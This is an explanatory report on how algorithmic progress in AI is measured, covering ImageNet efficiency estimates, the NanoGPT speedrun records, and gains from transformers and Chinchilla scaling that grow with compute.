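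| α_year | α_compute | Yearly rise in C | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.253 | 0.328 | 42 months |
| 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.328 | 8 months |
| 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.328 | 2.4 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu can estimate the two effects only because real budgets differ within a year. These differences give limited information, however, and they report that very different sets of coefficients often fit almost equally well. To stabilize the results, they added a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Without it, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the data terms.

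A reader asked them online whether compute and algorithms reinforce each other, so that a balanced improvement in both beats a large improvement in either one. They replied that their equation assumes one can substitute for the other, and that they couldn't test this assumption with their data. They said it would help to have a more varied dataset, with models trained on unusually large or small amounts of compute and data for their year. More than half of the models in their dataset had trained on the same images, which left the data terms especially uncertain.

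Running the missing experiments could also have made compute and data look more important than they are, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale. Few researchers try to make modern methods work well at that scale.

Using the variation in compute within a year may bias the estimate, because researchers don't choose their budgets at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers a laboratory that learns from small experiments that its methods are unusually good. A regression underestimates algorithmic progress if the laboratory responds with a larger training run, because it attributes some of the benefit of the methods to scale, and overestimates it if the laboratory decides that a smaller run is enough.

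Whitfill simulated the problem with a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the hidden quality of the methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which nobody has measured. Whitfill was criticizing a language-model study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), but the argument applies to almost any estimate from published models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's. Experiments that assign compute or algorithms independently of each other would avoid the bias.

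Hernandez and Brown's retraining comes closer to such an experiment. They measured the compute each network needed on the same images, so they didn't have to infer the effect of compute from differences between laboratories. But they tested few networks, and their designers had sized each one for the budgets of its time.

### How later researchers have used the two rates

Researchers have since applied both designs to language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adopted Erdil and Besiroglu's approach, while other studies look for successive models that reach a fixed capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the two approaches "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph", and finds serious weaknesses in both. Across the studies it reviews, the error bars on the rate of progress range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

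Comparing published models at a fixed capability can give absurd results when few models qualify. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that extending that monthly rate over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the method more carefully and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. Those models differed in their training data as well as their methods, whereas Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study kept the images fixed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* fixed both data and model size in a language-model speedrun and found algorithmic progress of about 1.6-fold a year, close to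 the AlexNet study's 1.7-fold.

Experiments have also raised doubts about the assumption that progress is steady over time. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute budgets, rather than time, may explain much of the measured gain in language models, because some methods save more compute at larger scale.

In the online discussion, Erdil and Besiroglu advised against using a single figure for algorithmic progress to predict when AI will reach a given level. They said that some progress on ImageNet doesn't transfer to other tasks, and that researchers improve faster on a benchmark that gives them immediate feedback. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had already halved Hernandez and Brown's rate for a similar reason.

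Forecasters still use the nine-month figure. *GATE* converts it to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and treats another four orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress as more likely than not. That progress would take 10 years at this rate, or between 4 and 28 years at the rates in Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

The difference between the two ImageNet rates can also change a model's central result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems doing AI research could cause progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. One condition is that efficiency must grow faster than research effort, so the ratio of their growth rates must exceed 1. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, giving Erdil and Besiroglu's a weight of one-sixth, and gets a ratio of 1.07. Replacing their nine-month doubling time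 with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months would lower the ratio to 0.99. That change is small compared with Tadepalli's range for the ratio, 0.45 to 2.52. The rate of efficiency growth is the model's largest source of uncertainty.

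## The NanoGPT speedrun: measuring progress on a small language model

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model to predict web text to a fixed standard in the least time, using eight H100 chips. The model is about the size of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter network that OpenAI released in 2019. Keller Jordan, who also wrote airbench94, started the contest in 2024. By March 2026, entrants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Hans Gundlach estimated from their records that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year, though this estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

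### The target and the rules

The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The target is a mean loss of 3.28 on the first 10,485,760 tokens of its validation set, which entrants may not train on. At that loss, the network gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e⁻³·²⁸, or 3.8%, about the same as guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. Guessing at random from the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

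The target and the starting time come from Andrej Karpathy's *llm.c*, a program that trained GPT-2 small on 10 billion FineWeb tokens. According to Willison (2024), that run took 90 minutes on eight A100s and cost $20. The same run takes half as long on eight H100s.

The contest's rules appear in its documentation, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Entrants may not change the stream of training or validation tokens. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their mean loss is no higher than 3.28. They also may not use extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of untimed compilation. Almost everything else is allowed, although the main track limits a network to roughly 124 million active parameters per token.

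The data rule fixes the source of the text but not how much of it a program uses. A recipe that reaches 3.28 after one billion tokens beats one that needs ten billion, because every token takes compute to process. The rule also excludes better ways of splitting text into tokens. In January 2025 one contributor finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record of 2.99, by nearly halving the vocabulary. Jordan lists the run as notable but not as a record.

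A second track uses a 350-million-parameter model and a target of 2.92. A third counts optimizer steps (updates to the weights) instead of seconds. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization and some other settings, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The score ignores how long each step takes, so faster code doesn't help and slower optimizers aren't penalized. In May 2026 the best human result was 2,990 steps, and an AI agent run by Prime Intellect reached 2,930. A later leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists an agent at 2,726 steps and reports that it closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. That percentage and the other entries imply a human record of about 2,600 steps and a starting point of about 3,290.

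### From 45 minutes to seven seconds

| Date | Time | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Retuned step size, rotary embeddings |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 min | ReLU², QK-norm, new initialization, after small Muon improvements |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 min | Extra skip connections, capped outputs |
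| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | Value embeddings, low-precision output layer, shorter attention windows |
| About October 2025 | 2.3 min | Document alignment, growing attention windows, FlashAttention 3 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Bigram hash embedding, paired attention heads, faster GPU code |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Large n-gram table, more 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers |
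| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a 37-billion-token lookup table |

Many of the early changes modernized the network. Rotary embeddings encode each token's position by rotating vectors through a position-dependent angle. ReLU² squares the positive outputs of each unit. QK-norm rescales the vectors that attention compares when each token draws information from earlier ones. FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool that lets a program skip comparisons between tokens that are far apart or in different documents. It cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03.

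The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then began to fall again. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contributor responsible for most of that drop, describes the changes. One was to train on only the first 2,048 tokens of each document. A FineWeb document can run to 70,000 tokens, so a single one could previously supply a quarter of the text used for one update. With the limit, each update uses text from at least 128 documents, and the network never starts in the middle of one.

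The last record in the table is of a different kind. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used the computer's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Brunborg reports that training time fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a factor of six. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On these passages the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

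This record doesn't fit well into a comparison with fixed data. Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and Brunborg's program uses nearly four times as many. Building the table also takes almost no floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP count would miss most of the work. The network needs the table whenever it makes predictions. The analyses below all predate this record.

### Sorting the records by type

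Two analyses used Anthropic's Claude models to classify the records. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach asked Claude to choose the single category that best described each record, such as "architecture" or "optimizer", and spot-checked the answers against the contest's logs. Architecture accounted for the largest share of the gain. The category covers activation functions, skip connections and similar choices, but no change as large as replacing the transformer.

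Gundlach calls the sorting subjective. FlexAttention, for example, could count as either architecture or software. The shares are also approximate because each record is assigned to only one category. The record of 16 January 2025 combined a new attention pattern, merged weight matrices, a changed optimizer setting and a faster way of running Muon, but its whole gain counts toward one category.

In April, METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by the originality of the idea and by its source. The speed-ups from these categories multiply to the total speed-up of 31 times.

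| Source of the idea | Speed-up | Share on a multiplicative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | 14% |

Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate produced a speedup of about 21x, which leaves only about 1.5x for the deeper ones, including Muon. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing techniques, and Muon was the only invention in that group. A third of the later records introduced new ideas.

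### How much of the time saved came from fewer FLOPs

To separate savings in computation from faster execution, Gundlach had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, estimate the training tokens and training FLOPs of each record. The FLOPs fell by almost the same factor as the training time. Faster execution, through changes such as better use of the chips and lower-precision arithmetic, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. A 31-fold speed-up therefore consists of a roughly 28-fold reduction in FLOPs and 1.1-fold faster execution.

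Figures in Jordan's documentation support this for the first eight months. Training tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time fell by a factor of 15. If the FLOPs per token stayed about the same, faster execution accounts for the remaining factor of 1.1.

Faster execution had little room to contribute, because the baseline was already efficient. By the 6ND rule, Karpathy's run took 6 × 1.24 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. In 45 minutes, eight H100s could perform at most 2.1 × 10¹⁹ in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization was therefore about 35%, so even perfect use of the chips would have made training only 2.9 times faster. (Eight-bit arithmetic raises that limit somewhat.)

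The factor of 1.1 is a net figure, however. Three of the early records mainly made execution faster, by a combined factor of 1.33, so other changes must have slowed it. Sharing Muon's arithmetic among the chips cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1, partly undoing a slowdown that Muon had introduced. A newer version of PyTorch cut it to 12.0, and 16-bit activations later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8.

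The later records show the same pattern. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists about 28 seconds of savings and classifies 9 of those seconds as engineering. That third of the period's gain is a factor of about 1.09 on a multiplicative scale, nearly as much as Gundlach's net figure for the entire contest. Some of the changes listed as machine learning also made execution faster. For example, updating the embedding and output layers only every second step halves the traffic between chips for those weights.

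Without continual engineering, utilization would probably have fallen as the runs became shorter and the networks acquired more small operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that large companies also have to work hard to keep utilization constant as chips get faster and training is spread over more of them. An outsider who saw the same utilization every year would wrongly conclude that the company had made no progress of this kind. Gundlach adds that many such methods matter because they make it possible to train larger models, not because they make a given model cheaper to train.

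### Non-FLOP gains before 2024

Karpathy's 2024 baseline already included FlashAttention and compiled code, so earlier gains in execution don't appear in the contest. Gundlach estimated them from the cost of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training it cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Over that period the price of a FLOP fell about 11-fold, and Karpathy used about a third as many FLOPs, partly because of better data. Hence

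50,000 ÷ (11 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.25.

This leftover factor covers faster execution and other non-FLOP gains, but it also includes the errors in every other number. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 passed through its training text. Gundlach assumed 10 epochs, and notes that assuming 20 can push the result below one, which would mean that execution became less efficient. He thinks the prices and epoch counts could easily be wrong by a factor of four, which would put the true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, rather than 2.25.

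The hardware factor also looks too high. Gundlach took the H100's peak speed as 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which in 16-bit arithmetic applies only to matrices with half of their entries set to zero in a regular pattern. The peak for ordinary training is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With that figure, the price of a FLOP fell only 5.5-fold, and the non-FLOP gain doubles to about 4.5. Assuming 20 epochs would then reduce the gain to a believable 2.25.

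A second estimate puts the contribution of better execution much higher. METR reports that Parker Whitfill calculated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, including better execution, whereas Gundlach's figures imply a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Both found that FLOP efficiency grew 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. If Whitfill's rate covers the same seven years, execution contributed a factor of 17 to 26 in his estimate, compared with about 2.5 in Gundlach's. The finding that reductions in FLOPs account for nearly all of the gain is therefore reasonably secure for 2024 to 2026, but we can infer little from it about the five years before.

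### The starting date and the annual rate

Gundlach gets a rate of 1.6-fold a year by spreading a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 (the seventh root of 30 is about 1.6). But entrants made the whole gain in about two years, which is a rate of √30, or about 5.5-fold a year.

The argument for counting from 2019 is that the baseline has a 2019 architecture and many of the improvements existed before the contest began. For example, Jordan added rotary embeddings nine days after Karpathy published the baseline, but they date from 2021. Counting from May 2024 mostly measures how fast a group of enthusiasts can apply existing techniques, rather than algorithmic progress.

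The argument against dating the baseline to 2019 is that nobody has shown that Karpathy's 45 minutes was the best time possible with 2019 methods. The record that introduced rotary embeddings also retuned the step size, which a researcher could have done in 2019. If that retuning alone would have cut the baseline to 35 minutes, the total gain would be 24-fold instead of 31-fold. The annual gain over seven years would barely change, from 1.63-fold to 1.57-fold, because the error is spread over a long interval, but over 22 months it would fall from 6.6-fold to 5.7-fold.

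A third choice is to start in January 2025, when the contest had largely caught up with published research. More of the gain after that came from new ideas, so the record dates are closer to the dates of the discoveries. The table compares the three choices for two end points, using months instead of whole years.

| Starting point | Yearly gain to 1.43 min (March 2026) | Yearly gain to 6.7 s (October 2026) |
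|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's release, February 2019 (45 min) | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Start of the contest, May 2024 (45 min) | 6.6× | 12× |
| After catching up, January 2025 (3.14 min) | 2.0× | 6.4× |

The rates from 2019 and from January 2025 are more defensible than the one from May 2024 for forecasting how fast researchers discover better methods. Measured up to March 2026, those two rates are similar, at 1.6 and 2.0, so the choice of end date matters more than the choice between the two starting dates. Because the interval since January 2025 is short, the final record alone triples the rate over that period. A forecaster who excludes that record because it drew on extra text would still have to decide whether to exclude the 39.9-second record, which also relied on a large n-gram table.

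A yearly rate of progress also depends on how much work people put in. METR (2026) returned to the contest in July and used interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's analysis of the code to estimate the human labour behind 82 records. The total was about 1,650 hours, of which roughly 1,300 came in the 15 months after the record of 13 January 2025. Over that period the record time fell by 57%, and each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work throughout. The 1,300 hours are equivalent to about half a full-time researcher over those months. If twice as many people had worked on the contest, the yearly rate might have been much higher even if improvements had been just as hard to find.

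The labour figures are rough. They leave out around 500 further hours that one of the two contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work of researchers whose papers the entrants used. METR found that invented improvements took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as imported ones, which supports treating the months before January 2025 separately.

Gundlach compared the speedrun's rate of 1.61-fold a year with the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which he and his colleagues retrained older and newer designs at several scales. For models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, those experiments imply a gain of 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, which he calls suspiciously close to the speedrun's rate. The two figures cover different years and different changes. The experiments include the switch to transformers, which the speedrun's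 baseline already used. For 2019 to 2023, where the periods overlap, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold.

Gundlach suggests that some speedrun methods don't work at larger sizes, that entrants have fitted their programs too closely to the benchmark, and that the experiments may have missed some innovations. Another, simpler reason may be that applying the average rate to 2019–2023 assumes steady progress, which can't be checked using the contest records. An entrant in 2024 could use a method from 2020 or one from the week before, and either would appear in the records under the date of entry.

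### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so how well the speedrun measures AI progress depends on whether its methods also help larger networks. Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains in the 350-million-parameter track than in the main one. Most of the progress there came in a single step, when entrants scaled up the recipe from the smaller track. This is direct evidence that the methods transfer, but only to a network about three times as large. Because the techniques were scaled up together, it is also impossible to tell which of them helped the larger network.

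Training curves for a network with 1.5 billion parameters also show gains similar to those at 124 million, though again slightly smaller. Jordan reports that scaling up the recipe of 18 October 2024 to this size matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, for $233. Karpathy's baseline had cost $576, 2.5 times as much.

At 124 million parameters, the recipes of that day were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline, so about 70% of the gain, on a multiplicative scale, remained when the model was twelve times as large. The comparison is loose, because one target is a test score and the other a loss. It also covers only the first six or seven records, most of which used techniques that other researchers had already published.

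Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. He gives the example of logit softcapping, which squeezes the network's output scores so that none can exceed a fixed limit. Lowering the limit from 30 to 15 saved nearly 5% of the training time in January 2025. But softcapping came from Google's Gemma 2, a family of much larger models, so it had already worked at a larger scale in some form. The exact limit may not transfer, because it was tuned for a network that trains for three minutes rather than months.

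Some later improvements depend even more on the set-up. In 2025 a contributor found that training ran faster with 56 or 72 scalars, the adjustable numbers that weight connections between layers, than with 64. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the saving at about 1.5 seconds and tentatively attributes it to the way eight chips divide the numbers among themselves. The saving was about 1% of the record time at that point, as much as many genuine improvements to learning produce. The n-gram tables of 2026 supply knowledge that a network trained for under a minute hasn't had time to learn, but a model trained on trillions of tokens would probably know much of it already.

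Muon is the best evidence of transfer. Jordan and his collaborators developed it through the CIFAR-10 and NanoGPT contests, and METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, Chinese language models with thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, later adopted it. A failed training run at that size is very expensive, so the developers must have had good reason to expect an advantage over the usual optimizer, AdamW. They also had to adapt it. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, added a mechanism to stop attention scores from growing out of control, which had not been a problem in the small models.

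Muon's adoption doesn't show how large its advantage is or that the advantage grows with scale. According to Jordan, Muon uses training tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as Adam in the speedrun, while adding less than 2% to the time per step. METR suggests that Muon's advantage may grow with scale, but Gundlach found no strong dependence on scale in any of the speedrun's methods.

Muon is also only one technique, and people cite it because it succeeded. The record that introduced it cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26, which is 7% of the 31-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Many of the imported techniques had already been shown to work in larger models before contestants adopted them. The hundreds of small adjustments behind the later records are the least certain to carry over to larger models, and testing them would require training large models with and without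 them.

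## LSTMs and transformers compared at several compute budgets: gains that grow with scale

The NanoGPT records measure each improvement at roughly one model size. Gundlach and his colleagues trained older and newer designs over a range of compute budgets, and found that the gain from the most important change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, grows with the budget. They wanted to explain an estimate that algorithms had made language model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023.

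### Where the 22,000 comes from

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made that estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by regression on published models, the method already applied to ImageNet. They gathered more than 200 evaluations on three standard collections of text, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted the equation

L = A / (N e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β,

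where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the year. With each year that passes, a model performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The test text was the same for every model but the training text was not, so better data counts as algorithmic progress in this estimate.

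Across the versions of the equation that Ho and colleagues tried, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Nine years contain 14.4 such halvings, which gives a gain of 2^14.4, or about 22,000-fold. The nine-year gain would be 28-fold at the slow end of the interval and about 10¹⁹-fold at the fast end. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones.

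Whitfill aimed the selection-bias argument, described earlier for ImageNet, at this study, and also roughly estimated the size of the bias. The regression calculates progress in the use of data by dividing a yearly improvement by β, the benefit of extra data. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 while leaving the yearly improvement unchanged makes the estimated rate of progress nine times slower. Because the rate compounds, applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

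Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overcorrects. The experiments first subtract the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, whereas Ho and colleagues generally left it in. Leaving it in makes β smaller, since total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms than the reducible part, but it also makes the yearly improvement smaller, and Ho and colleagues report that the choice hardly changes their halving times. Even so, Ho wrote in 2026 for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", and gave the study's interval on updated data as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

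### Single changes on a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and compares each new token with them directly.

They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a 3.6-million-parameter network with an older one and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%. All their models trained on the same web text, C4, so better data could not contribute to any gains.

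| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer step-size schedules | under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that approximates an early design, with an older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured reduction was 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted reduction was 21.7 times and the measured reduction was 7.9 times. They compare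 this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Jordan's CIFAR-10 techniques showed the same pattern when he removed them one at a time from the finished program.

Part of the shortfall comes from measurement, because they estimated the combined gains from lines fitted to networks of many sizes but had no such lines for the single changes. Estimating the combined gains from individual training curves instead gives 2.7 for the four later changes and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. The fairer comparison for the four changes is therefore probably 3.55 against 2.7, which is a much smaller shortfall.

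Whichever figure is right, the gain for small models is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9 by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This gives a total of about 76.

### Two power laws with different exponents

They then trained the LSTM and both transformers at a dozen or more sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformers. They tuned the step size separately for each design. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the remaining loss followed a power law in training compute C:

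LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponents determine how much compute each design needs for further improvement. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute for the LSTM and 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much for the transformer. Each halving multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18. The table applies the two formulas to four targets.

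| Reducible loss | Transformer FLOPs | LSTM FLOPs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| 1.7 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 120 |
| 0.85 | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,200 |

Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29 for the first two rows. The small differences probably come from rounding in the published exponents.

The same calculation works for any two power laws. If the older method's reducible loss is aC^(−p) and the newer method's is bC^(−q), equating the older method's loss at compute C with the newer method's at C/f(C) gives the gain

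f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

When p and q are equal, the gain does not depend on C. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, which is the more natural scale for someone training a transformer.

The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between the two as constant. Taken literally, the difference in exponents would make that gain grow only about twofold between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOPs, compared with about 500-fold for the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Changing the optimizer from gradient descent to AdamW also made little difference to the exponent.

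*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already classed the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, partly because earlier research had found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite its estimate of a 20-fold to 50-fold gain near 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Their own fitted lines give a gain of more than 100-fold there, so the two studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

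The regression of Ho and colleagues was unlikely to detect this pattern. Their main equation used the same exponents for every design and represented the transformer as a fixed percentage cut in loss. It put the transformer's gain at 8.4-fold for 10²² FLOPs and 9.6-fold for 10²⁵, almost no growth over three orders of magnitude. (An earlier version of the paper gave 7.2-fold.) If transformers really improve faster with compute than LSTMs do, large recent models will do better than such an equation predicts from their size, and the regression will attribute the difference to the passage of time. Ho and colleagues also tried equations whose exponents could change over time. These fitted about as well, so the published results don't show which kind is right.

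### The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The second gain that grows with compute comes from dividing the budget better between parameters and training tokens, without changing the architecture. Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget, raising the number of parameters N means lowering the number of tokens D. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the training text 1.9 times longer. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should instead grow by roughly a factor of three.

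Gundlach and colleagues trained no models for this comparison. They took the Chinchilla law as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Their formula gives these gains from switching:

| Training compute | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 3.7 |
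| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOPs and diverge at larger budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is one reason the correction took until 2022, since the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022. Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models, there is no public record of how developers split compute between model size and training data. Any laboratory that trained smaller models on more text than the rule prescribed gained less from the correction than the table shows.

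### Adding up to 3,360

The gains below are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other changes tested | 2.6 | 12% |
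| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the total. Without them, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered would have made training only 2.6 times more efficient. They left better data and tokenizers out of this sum because the available estimates were too uncertain.

The total gain depends heavily on the compute budget. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used an earlier version of the results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) to calculate a gain of about 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The revised fits give roughly the same number. The gain from the same inventions is therefore about 20 times larger for a laboratory with a 2023 budget than for a group training at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

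The estimate has also changed between versions. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930-fold, about twice the 3,360-fold in the latest revision. The latest figure is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the gap. The two estimates also cover different periods, since Gundlach and colleagues' total runs from 2012 to 2023 and the 22,000 covers only nine years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, eleven years would bring a gain of about 200,000-fold. Agreement with the earlier estimate is weak support in any case, because the interval around 22,000 includes almost any plausible total.

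Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts networks give a constant 2-fold gain, which may be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain over ordinary ("dense") transformers at 10²² FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. A commenter on the discussion page *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* explains why other studies might find smaller gains. Mixture-of-experts networks need several times as many training tokens per active parameter, so a comparison that gives both designs the same amount of data favours the dense one. The commenter estimates that the gain is 3-fold to 6-fold when each design gets the right amount of data, depending on how few of the blocks each token uses. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and give the scale-dependent changes an even larger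 share.

### Progress measured against different reference algorithms

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only its training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each larger run widens the transformer's lead over an LSTM trained with the same compute. Measured against dense transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2 every year, so the rate of improvement is 0%.

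After five years, the first measure would show an 11-fold gain in efficiency at a laboratory whose researchers had invented nothing. For the same series of models, effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year by the first measure and 4.1-fold by the second. Both measures are arithmetically correct, but the first gives the compute an LSTM would need to match this year's model, which few people have a practical reason to know.

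The 0% depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being constant. If that gain grows with compute, as the studies Forethought cites suggest, the laboratory would show some progress against dense transformers too. It would still show none against its own recipe, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether its researchers are still finding better methods.

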